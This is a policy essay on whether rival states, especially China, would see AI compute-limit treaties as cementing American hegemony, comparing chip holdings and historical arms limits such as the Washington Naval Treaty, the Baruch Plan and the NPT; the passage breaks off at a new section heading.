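# How Rival States View Agreements to Limit AI Computing Power

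## Limits on AI computing power and the charge of hegemony

A compute limit restricts how much computing power a state or company may own, buy, make or use for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who want governments to slow the development of the most capable AI systems often propose an international agreement centered on such a limit, much as earlier treaties capped warships and missiles. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and the United States and its allies dominate the industry that makes them. China is a distant second. Any limit would therefore start from unequal holdings, and a government with less computing power may adopt the hegemonic reading, the belief that a limit offered as safety or arms control really serves to preserve the leading state's dominance.

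A government can hold that belief and still sign a treaty, perhaps because it expects to fall further behind without one or would get something in return. How a state describes a limit therefore doesn't determine how it will respond when offered one.

### Why chips are the target

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence, takes data, algorithms, engineers and compute. Compute is the easiest of these for an outsider to see and count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that help governments control it. Large-scale training can be detected because it often needs thousands of specialized chips in one place and a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them, which is much harder to do with data, an algorithm or a finished model. Officials can measure compute by counting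 chips and multiplying by the performance of each. A handful of firms do nearly all the work at several steps of the supply chain, such as design and fabrication. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and one Taiwanese foundry fabricates most of the chips inside AI data centers.

A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia illustrates how much outsiders can learn. For *Huawei Horinger*, analysts at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, worked largely from satellite images. They judged that a building was running when its structure was complete and its cooling tower fans left colored motion traces in the images. At one building, they also noted parked cars. They estimated power from the cooling equipment, then compute from the power and the likely chip models. By August 2026, they put the site's capacity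 at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Satellite images cannot show what those chips are computing, which is one reason why verifying that parties are keeping to an agreement usually also involves inspectors or checks on the chips themselves.

Control through compute weakens with time because better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. A treaty that capped training runs would have to keep lowering its cap, and inspectors would have to check ever smaller sites. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, control through compute would probably fail altogether. The weaker side would therefore be agreeing to a series of lower caps, each of which someone would have to set.

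### Agreed limits and imposed ones

An agreed limit on compute binds the states that drafted it as well as their rivals. With an export control, one state restricts what others may sell or make available to a rival, without the rival's agreement and without giving up any of its own chips.

American chip controls and a safety treaty also differ in purpose. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the controls as half of a strategy to widen the gap with China in computing power as far as possible. The controls hold back China's supply, while American industrial policy and foreign partnerships expand supply at home. A safety treaty need not have that aim, but it would apply to the same chips, and Washington would be negotiating it while enforcing the controls.

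Some American advice openly combines AI safety talks with the pursuit of American primacy. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, recommends a narrow dialogue on AI safety together with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. He argues that Beijing will accept real constraints only once it fears the American lead. A Chinese official could cite this advice as proof that safety talks and American primacy go together.

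### How unequal the holdings are

The size of the US lead over China in AI computing power depends on what one counts. The latest estimate counts compute by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in figures dated 27 October 2026, uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. China's share includes the chips it makes itself.

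The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Epoch AI calculates from the same data that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These figures are based on chip sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and they exclude smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

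Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations to track chips leaving legal channels and chips for sale inside China. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which would be roughly a third of all the compute in China and about 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Including smuggled chips raises China's share of the world's compute from about 5 percent to about 8 percent at the median estimate, or to 12 or 13 percent at the top of the range.

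*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older study that used a different method, found a narrower gap. In its dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 percent of total performance and China about 15 percent. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

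China's measured share also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent when the same ownership data is measured in gigawatts of power. This is higher than its share in H100-equivalents because less efficient chips count for more when measured by power. The gap is smaller still in the number of chips, with CSIS projecting 14.3 million accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. Treaty drafters would have to choose one of these units, and states would have reason to contest the choice.

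Production is more unequal than any of the holdings. In a September 2026 comparison of the two leading chip designers, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent (6 percent at the extremes of the error range). Epoch AI based the Huawei figure on each source of memory chips available to the company, including stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. These percentages compare rated performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap larger.

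Commentators who favor strict controls tend to quote starker figures. McGuire puts Chinese production at about 2 percent of the computing power of American firms, which is a different comparison but broadly compatible with less stark estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and claims that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that a thirteenfold rise would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. All of these estimates put China behind, but the reported size of the gap depends partly on what each commentator is arguing for.

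National totals may also be the wrong measure. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep pace, and that it could already match clusters of about 100,000 processors. The largest American clusters have since grown well beyond that size. By Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese site at Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site.

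### The claim and the reply

In online debates about slowing AI, skeptics have argued that China will see any treaty to reduce GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) as an attempt to cement American hegemony in AI, and will almost certainly not consent to it. Their reasons are that American actions on AI have so far looked hostile from Beijing, and that the experts who advise the Chinese leadership do not take catastrophic risk from AI seriously.

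Supporters reply that China's consent does not depend on a strong AI safety movement there. A fairly small number of people would make the decision, and the United States might win them over if it tried hard enough and was willing to make trades and sacrifices. Skeptics still object that leaders who do not believe in the danger will not make concessions to avoid it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the skeptics describe how states would perceive a treaty and the reply concerns what terms they would accept. A state might well see a treaty as hegemonic and still sign it if offered enough in return. The positions do conflict over the skeptics' stronger claim, that weaker states would see any limit as hegemonic. That claim is false if a weaker state proposes a limit itself or accepts one on equal terms. If it turns down generous terms, the reply becomes harder to defend.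 The leading state may also never make a serious offer, which would leave the dispute unresolved.

McGuire holds an expert version of the skeptical view. He writes that Beijing would treat any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as a form of arms control, which leading People's Liberation Army strategists describe as a "struggle" by which great powers protect their advantages. Yet he also thinks that China would probably find talks worthwhile if it faced a wide and growing gap and the talks put even modest constraints on American AI. If so, a larger American lead should make China more willing to negotiate. This conflicts with the online skeptics' view that American hostility causes China's distrust, which suggests that tighter controls would make matters worse.

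### A worked example

The phrase "cementing hegemony" covers several different effects on the balance between states. In a simple illustration of how they differ, state A has 100 units of compute and state B has 20.

| Rule | A | B | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 5:1 | 80 |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 20 | 5:1 | 80 |
| Proportional cut of one half | 50 | 10 | 5:1 | 40 |
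| Equal ceiling of 60, on the first day | 60 | 20 | 3:1 | 40 |
| Equal ceiling of 60, after B builds up to it | 60 | 60 | 1:1 | 0 |
| No agreement: A doubles and denies chips to B | 200 | 20 | 10:1 | 180 |
| Equal cap on each training run only | 100 | 20 | 5:1 | 80 |

The charge of hegemony fits the freeze best, since it makes A's lead a legal requirement. A proportional cut is more ambiguous, because B can complain that the ratio has not changed, while A can answer that it gave up 50 units to B's 10 and that the gap has halved. The equal ceiling is the hardest of these terms for A to accept, since A gives up 40 units and B gives up nothing. *alesziegler's quick takes*, an informal forum post, predicts that China might agree to a ceiling that is equal for both countries but not to a permanently lower rank, because its leaders remember how far behind it was in 1990 and how many fields it has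 caught up in since.

An equal ceiling can still leave the two states unequal, though. If A keeps its export controls after the treaty, B may never get from 20 to 60. The ceiling is also equal only in the unit the treaty uses. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, so if each state were limited to one million chips, the one with B300s could have nearly seven times as much computing power by that measure.

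A cap on single training runs would probably be set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run. It would stop both sides from training above a certain size but leave their total holdings unchanged. If the cap allowed runs of 10 units, A could carry out ten at once and B two, and A could also operate far more copies of its finished models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute also keeps growing while both sides comply with a pause in training, so a party that cheats later reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even if the gap in capabilities has not changed.

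A freeze at 5:1 can be better for B than no treaty. Suppose A starts with 100 units of compute and B with 20, and A adds compute 25 times as fast as B, which is close to the ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's output. By the time A has added 100 units, B has added 4, and the ratio has gone from 5:1 to more than 8:1. (The real comparison is looser, since Nvidia sells to many countries and China obtains some foreign chips.) Whether B agrees depends on how it expects its own chipmaking to develop. A government that expects to stay behind should want an early freeze, and one that expects to catch up in the 2030s should refuse. The charge that a freeze is hegemonic therefore rests partly on a forecast about Chinese chipmaking.

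The date a freeze takes effect matters for the same reason. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026). If a freeze took effect nine months after signing, the leader could add a great deal of computing power in the meantime, and the delay would reward a rush to buy chips.

### Four questions to ask of any limit

The example deals only with quantities. A government weighing a real proposal would also consider other factors, and four questions cover most of them.

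1. Who wrote the limit? A state that helped to draft the terms has less ground for calling them a foreign imposition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by American researchers, would have the United States and China lead jointly as the first members of its governing council. Joint leadership of an American text is still something less than joint authorship.

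2. What does the limit do to the ratio? The answer needs a unit, a base date and a comparison with what would happen otherwise. It should also cover the right to grow, since a state can live with a low number today more easily than with a ban on ever raising it.

3. Who enforces it? Inspection can itself be the grievance, if the inspectors come from the rival or if the rival controls the technology that does the checking. But the burden need not fall on the weaker side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches a scenario in which an American company builds a system able to automate almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two governments settle on a mostly one-directional agreement under which China checks that American development is slow. Monitoring falls mainly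 on the United States because that is where the chips are. It is only a scenario, but it shows that a compute limit can restrain the leader above all.

4. What does the weaker side receive? In the same scenario China might get access to the previous generation of AI models or a direct share of the economic gains. Looser export controls would be another obvious payment, and one that alters the ratio directly. A limit that offers nothing in return has to rest on the weaker side's own fear of the technology.

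### How to weigh what states say

Some kinds of evidence about a government's view are more reliable than others, and they often conflict. The best evidence is action that requires some sacrifice, such as signing and ratifying an agreement, admitting inspectors, giving up equipment, or rejecting a favorable offer. Official statements come next. They put the government on record, but it writes them for an audience and can word them to avoid firm commitments. State media show what the leadership wants people to hear, which may be harsher or softer than what its diplomats say in private. Scholars and military writers show which arguments are circulating, and some of them advise decision-makers, but what they write doesn't commit the government.

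Foreign accounts need the most care. McGuire reports that at the only US–China dialogue on AI safety under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He was well placed to know who came and what they raised, so that part of his account deserves some weight. His inference that Beijing values such talks only as a way to get better chips deserves less, because he is arguing for tighter controls, and because a government that regards those controls as its main grievance would raise them at any meeting, whatever it thought about safety.

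Conduct can be ambiguous too. A state that builds up its own chip industry may be preparing to break out of a future limit, or it may only be protecting itself against the next embargo. Secrecy is also hard to interpret, because a weaker state has reasons to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses, and CSIS expects China to hide both.

The charge of hegemony may be sincere, a bargaining move, or both. A negotiator who believes a treaty is unfair has good reason to say so loudly, because the complaint may bring better terms. The state's response to new terms is better evidence of its motives than its tone. If it drops the charge once it gets a better ratio or a payment, its real objection was to the distribution. If it refuses even an equal ceiling, the obstacle is probably something else, perhaps the inspections, a belief that the other side will cheat, or a wish to win the race.

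## Earlier arms limits that the weaker side called unequal: 1922, 1946 and 1968

Japan in 1922, the Soviet Union in 1946 and India in 1968 each faced an arms limit that stronger powers had largely written, and officials in each country called it unequal. Japan signed, then gave notice twelve years later that it would withdraw. The Soviet Union refused, and India stayed out of a treaty that nearly every other state eventually joined. The complaint was much the same each time, so it can't by itself explain why the responses differed.

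### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan competed to build ever larger battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap American ships if the others did the same. Under the resulting treaty, the three powers abandoned their building programs, scrapped every capital ship (battleship or battle cruiser) not on an agreed list, and promised to start almost no new ones for ten years. The treaty also capped the tonnage each of its five signatories could hold as it replaced old ships. Its text appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

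| Signatory | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three totals for capital ships are in the ratio 5:5:3. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines had limits on the size of each ship but not on how many a country could have.

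Since 1907, Japanese planners had wanted a fleet 70 percent as strong as the American one. Sadao Asada, a historian writing in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), traces the figure to a rule of thumb that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defending one. If Japan had 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, too weak to attack by this rule. At 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough. Japanese intelligence reports suggested that American planners used the same rule, so ten percentage points could seem to each navy like the margin between winning and losing a war. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

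The head of the Japanese delegation, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, did not think Japan could reach 70 percent by building. He had designed its plan for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, but in February 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. A recession then made the plan even harder to afford. He thought that rejecting 60 percent would lead to a race that would ruin Japan's finances and probably leave it with a worse ratio. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from the Japanese national archives, also gives cost and cooperation with Washington as his reasons. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw that mutual cuts would shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat.

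Robert Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record, quotes the minutes of a meeting on 2 December 1921 at which the minister told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he believed Japan deserved 70 percent. He then asked how he could justify 60 percent to his own people. He suggested it would help if the United States promised to build no more fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, in return for a similar Japanese promise about Formosa and some smaller islands. Hughes would consider this only if Japan accepted the whole settlement, including the ratio.

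Japan got most of what he asked for. Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications, naval bases and repair facilities on listed Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the American plan would have scrapped. An American fleet arriving in the western Pacific would have few places to make repairs, and Asada judges that the treaty left neither navy able to wage an offensive war across the ocean. The freeze on fortifications gave Japan much of the security its planners had sought from the extra ten points.

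The United States may have given up little by accepting the freeze. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, an American general called the Philippines indefensible, and an admiral said the United States had held them for 38 years without fortifying them. But both men spoke after Japan had left the naval talks, and in 1921 Hughes had expected the American public to resist any promise of a freeze.

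The chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, rejected the settlement. He argued that the United States could use its huge industry to build warships once a war began, so a poorer country needed more ships in peacetime. He also held that a sovereign state had a right to parity, so even 70 percent was a concession. In Asada's account, he accused the Americans of replacing Japan's supremacy in the Far East with their own "hegemony" and of dictating an "unequal treaty". The minister, however, cabled Tokyo that Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy. Kato Kanji then sent his dissent to Tokyo without the minister's knowledge, but the minister had already obtained approval from the government and the country's most revered admiral.

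### Why Japan withdrew

Japan's ratio in capital ships was the same in 1934 as in 1922, so the ratio alone cannot explain why Japan accepted the treaty and later rejected it. The people in charge of its naval policy had changed. Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, the month the treaty took effect. Kato Kanji had become vice-chief of the Naval General Staff in 1922, and the defense policy of February 1923 reflected his views. It described a clash with the United States as inevitable because of American economic expansion in China and discrimination against Japanese immigrants, neither of which the naval ratio had caused.

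The treaty also turned some in the navy against it. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. To make up for the ships they lacked, commanders drilled their crews relentlessly at night, and in August 1927 four cruisers collided, causing 120 casualties. Kato Kanji told the commanders afterwards that the navy had thrown itself into such drills ever since it accepted the ratio.

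Supporters of a compute treaty hope to win over the few people in Beijing who would decide on it. In 1921 American negotiators won over the one powerful minister who decided for Japan, and he signed. Asada argues that the decision never gained lasting support because the minister had overruled his officers without persuading them. A Chinese leader could probably impose a compute limit on reluctant officials too, but the limit might not outlast him.

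By 1930 better terms no longer satisfied the treaty's opponents. The powers were meeting in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, the American ambassador forwarded a Japanese press report of virtual agreement on the overall ratio Japan wanted for these ships. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval Staff, objected because the American proposal still gave Japan only 60 percent in heavy cruisers and kept it from building new submarines before 1936.

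Japan gave notice in December 1934 under the treaty's exit clause, which allowed any party to end the treaty from the close of 1936 with two years' warning. In a note to American Secretary of State Hull, printed as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Hirosi Saito called for an end to the ratio system and for the abolition or strict limitation of "aggressive war vessels". He had proposed a common upper limit for all navies in a speech that November, according to a newspaper cable in Papers Past's *No Ratios*. When he delivered the notice, he added that Japan would discard half its navy in return for such a limit, according to a later report in Papers Past.

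This was an equal ceiling, and the weaker side had proposed it. If the powers had set it at half of Japan's capital-ship allowance, Japan would have given up 157,500 tons and the United States 367,500. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) expressed "genuine regret" at the notice but accepted Japan's right to give it. He objected to parity because the United States stood for equal security, not equal armaments. The American navy had two oceans to guard, so equal fleets would have left Japan the stronger power in the western Pacific.

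Nobody knows whether Japan would have kept to an equal ceiling. A report to the State Department described a group of younger officers, backed by Kato Kanji among others, who wanted parity or, failing that, freedom from any treaty. The report also suggested that the navy minister of the day may have sided with them mainly to keep order in the fleet. Japan had also invaded Manchuria by then, and its government, which was planning further expansion in China, had reasons to want a larger navy whatever the ratio. The resentment was real, but removing the ratio would probably not have ended the conflict. Japanese delegates walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts.

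### Battleships and chips

Japan's decision in 1922 is the best precedent for a rival accepting a lower limit than other powers, but its reasons for accepting apply poorly to AI. Limiting battleships saved money because they earned no revenue. A cap on AI chips would have an economic cost for both sides, because the chips earn revenue and have many civilian uses.

Distance also helped Japan. A fleet with 60 percent of American tonnage could withstand the American fleet near Japan, especially after the United States promised not to improve its nearby bases. China could not similarly offset a smaller national total of computing power by concentrating its chips close to home, because a model trained in Virginia can run anywhere with a network connection.

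The gap was also far smaller: Japan's admirals rebelled against a ratio of 1.67 to 1, whereas Epoch AI puts the American lead over China in compute at about seven to one. Japan could build its own battleships, so it could credibly threaten to leave the treaty. If China left a compute treaty today, it would have to rely on its own much smaller chip industry and whatever foreign chips it could still obtain. Its threat to withdraw would therefore be weaker, and it would have more reason to worry about being stuck with a bad deal.

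Finally, warships aged slowly. The treaty let a signatory replace a capital ship after twenty years, and a limit in tons was still meaningful after a decade. Even so, the cap on big-gun ships stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines, as the political scientist Hedley Bull observed (cited in Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer). A cap on chips would similarly encourage work on better algorithms, and it would go out of date much sooner than a limit on tonnage.

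### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mining onward, and would license and inspect the rest. The plan went beyond inspection because the same materials can fuel a power station or a bomb.

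Violators would face punishment, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. The limit would eventually be zero for every country, but during a transition of unstated length, the United States would keep its bombs while every other country opened its mines and laboratories.

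Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. According to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946), Gromyko called for an agreement to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. He wanted the stocks destroyed within three months of the agreement taking effect, and the controls worked out afterwards. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have had to disarm first and rely on Soviet assurances until controls were in place.

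Each government's plan required the other side to concede first. If Baruch's plan had broken down halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs and gained detailed knowledge of Soviet sites. If Gromyko's had broken down halfway, the United States would have given up its bombs without having inspected the Soviet program. No treaty could have removed American scientists' knowledge of how to build a bomb, even if both sides had carried out either plan fully and honestly.

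Moscow also objected to who would make decisions under the plan. On 24 July, Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Soviet Union would not accept the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the plan provided for majority decisions outside the Security Council's control and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". The United States did have the majority at the end of December 1946, when the commission adopted its proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

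Historians dispute whether Moscow would have accepted any plan. Those who doubt it point out that Stalin began a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and that foreign managers and inspectors would have had to work inside one of the most closed societies in the world. The Soviet papers in UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* strengthen this view. They show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed their negotiating position closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

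Others blame the American terms. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who had overseen an earlier draft, opposed Baruch's addition of punishments that no country could veto. The addition offered little practical protection, since a UN vote could not have forced a great power to submit, but it gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. According to Atomic Archive, neither country then changed its position for six months, so Washington never tested whether Moscow would have responded differently to a different order of steps.

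The Soviet papers make it more likely that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever Baruch offered. They don't prove it, because Stalin may have thought agreement was impossible because of the terms Baruch proposed. A Soviet refusal would have been much stronger evidence if the United States had offered to give up some of its bombs at an early stage. Washington could test China in the same way by offering to shut down some of its own computing capacity before China had to open its sites to inspection.

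The 1946 case comes closest to the technical problem with chips, because it also concerned a technology with both civilian and military uses. The political situation is very different, though. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, while China already has large data centers and capable AI companies. Civilian atomic power hardly existed then, so an international authority could have taken it over before anyone had built a business on it. Today an American president who wanted to put AI compute under international ownership would first have to take it from private companies.

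Inspection would also affect the two sides differently than in 1946, when the weaker side was the secretive one and had the most to lose from inspectors. Under a compute treaty, inspectors would spend much of their time in the United States, the stronger side. American researchers have proposed joint American and Chinese leadership for an AI treaty, which would address Gromyko's complaint about hostile majorities. But if either country could block decisions, it could also block its own punishment, which is the problem Baruch was trying to solve.

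### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, recognized only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, though France and China did not join until 1992. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear work. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for those negotiations and did not require the five to accept the inspections it imposed on other members.

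India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) is the best-known statement of its case. He published it shortly after India's nuclear tests that May, when he was a senior adviser to Prime Minister Vajpayee. He argued mainly from consistency, asking why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in Indian hands if they make the five recognised nuclear powers safer, and why India should devalue its own if the five go on treating the weapons as a currency of power. He called the different standards of security for different countries "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

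He also objected to the treaty's duration. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and without conditions. Singh argued that this made a temporary inequality permanent. He wrote that India could have lived with an undeclared capability in a world that had not formally legitimized the weapons of the five recognized nuclear powers. This may be partly hindsight, since India had already tested a device in 1974. But the difference between a temporary and a permanent limit matters for a compute freeze, because an unequal limit that expires or comes up for review leaves the weaker side some hope of improving its position.

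India's conduct supports its complaint up to a point, because it refused the 1968 treaty as unequal but backed limits that would apply equally to all countries. It called for a ban on nuclear testing in 1954 and for a non-discriminatory treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1965. It was also an original party to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, which apply the same prohibition to every member.

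The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is a less clear example. When it opened for signature in 1996, India rejected the kind of ban it had proposed 42 years earlier. Singh argued that a ban would preserve the established powers' lead, because they had already carried out more than 2,000 tests and no longer needed many more. He also considered it coercive that negotiators had added a last-minute clause making the treaty's entry into force depend on India and 43 other states. Like the powers it had criticized, India found a test ban easier to accept after doing its own tests in 1998, when it declared a moratorium and offered to formalize it.

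Others doubted that discrimination was India's real reason. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was militarily more secure in 1998 than a decade before and that talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a strong public desire for international recognition. Singh put security first. India had fought a war with China in 1962, China had tested a bomb in 1964, and Indian governments had sought an outside security guarantee without success. He was writing to justify the tests, but those events explain why India had more to lose from the treaty than most countries did. He also insisted that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and needed no one's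 approval for that status, so India objected to its own place among the non-nuclear states as well as to the division itself.

Around 190 states are still members, nearly all of them in the lower tier, which must forgo nuclear weapons. Most had no weapons program to give up. For a country that feared a neighbor's bomb more than it wanted its own, the treaty was useful because the neighbor would make the same promise and inspectors would check it. Members also gained easier access to civilian nuclear technology, and any of them could leave on three months' notice. Thomas Graham and Douglas Shaw (1998) attribute the treaty's 1995 extension partly to the belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Graham had led the American effort to win that extension, so he had an interest in stressing agreement over pressure.

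Many of the richer members had a further reason to join, which was part of Singh's complaint. American nuclear weapons protected Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of Europe, so these countries could do without their own. India had no such protector. Joining the treaty also did not mean that a state thought it was fair. Singh noted that the 113 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, most of them NPT members, still demanded the complete elimination of nuclear weapons within a fixed time.

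The NPT is a better guide to how smaller countries would view a compute limit than to how China would. China was one of the five recognized nuclear powers in 1968 and would very likely be one of the privileged parties to any agreement it negotiated with the United States. Countries that the two had left with small quotas would then bring the charge of apartheid against China as much as against the United States.

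Those countries would be giving up more than most NPT members did. Few governments in 1968 had a practical use for an atomic bomb, while almost all now want computing power for their companies and public services. The NPT could offer its members civilian reactors because inspectors can check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The same AI chips, however, can run a hospital's software by day and help train a dangerous model at night. A leading state could offer access to its models instead of chips, much as the United States offered its allies nuclear protection instead of bombs. But users would depend on the provider's continuing permission, which it could withdraw far more easily than it could take back a reactor.

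## China's record in arms control

China has both opposed and joined arms control treaties that favor the existing nuclear powers. In 1963 it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a way to protect those powers. By 1996 it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as one of them and signed a stricter test ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But it has never accepted a treaty limit on the number of its own nuclear weapons, and a cap on AI chips would be more like that kind of limit than like a test ban.

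### Two test bans and the NPT

In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground, and they already had years of results from tests above ground. China had not yet tested a bomb. On 31 July its government called the treaty "a big fraud" that would consolidate the three powers' monopoly, and proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons instead. China carried out its first nuclear test, which was above ground, in October 1964.

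China's charge against the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had some substance, because underground testing is harder for a country new to nuclear weapons. But its counterproposal would have required China to give up only a bomb it did not yet have. China's conduct also changed once its nuclear program had matured. It last tested in the atmosphere in 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would not do so again, but it never joined the treaty.

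The Chinese government still explains its nuclear weapons in the terms it used in 1963. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, says one purpose of the weapons is to "break the existing nuclear monopoly".

China, like India, had attacked the NPT as discriminatory, but it joined in March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, the group India said the treaty favored. China accepted limits on what it could supply to other countries, but its joining is weak evidence of whether it would accept the weaker position in an unequal agreement.

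The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is a better test case. It bans every nuclear explosion, which favors the countries that have already tested the most, as India complained. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45. In the white paper, Beijing claims to have carried out the fewest tests of any nuclear-weapon state, although standard counts give Britain 45 as well. China still signed the treaty on the first day, two months after its last announced test.

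Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until they and several other states do. China has nonetheless connected monitoring stations to the treaty's global network. According to the white paper, the treaty organization has certified five since December 2016 and a sixth, in Kunming, in August 2025. In 2020 the US State Department raised concerns about activity at China's Lop Nur test site but did not show that a nuclear explosion had occurred. China therefore accepted a limit that arguably preserved an American lead and, as far as outsiders can tell, has largely kept to it.

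### The largest arsenals first

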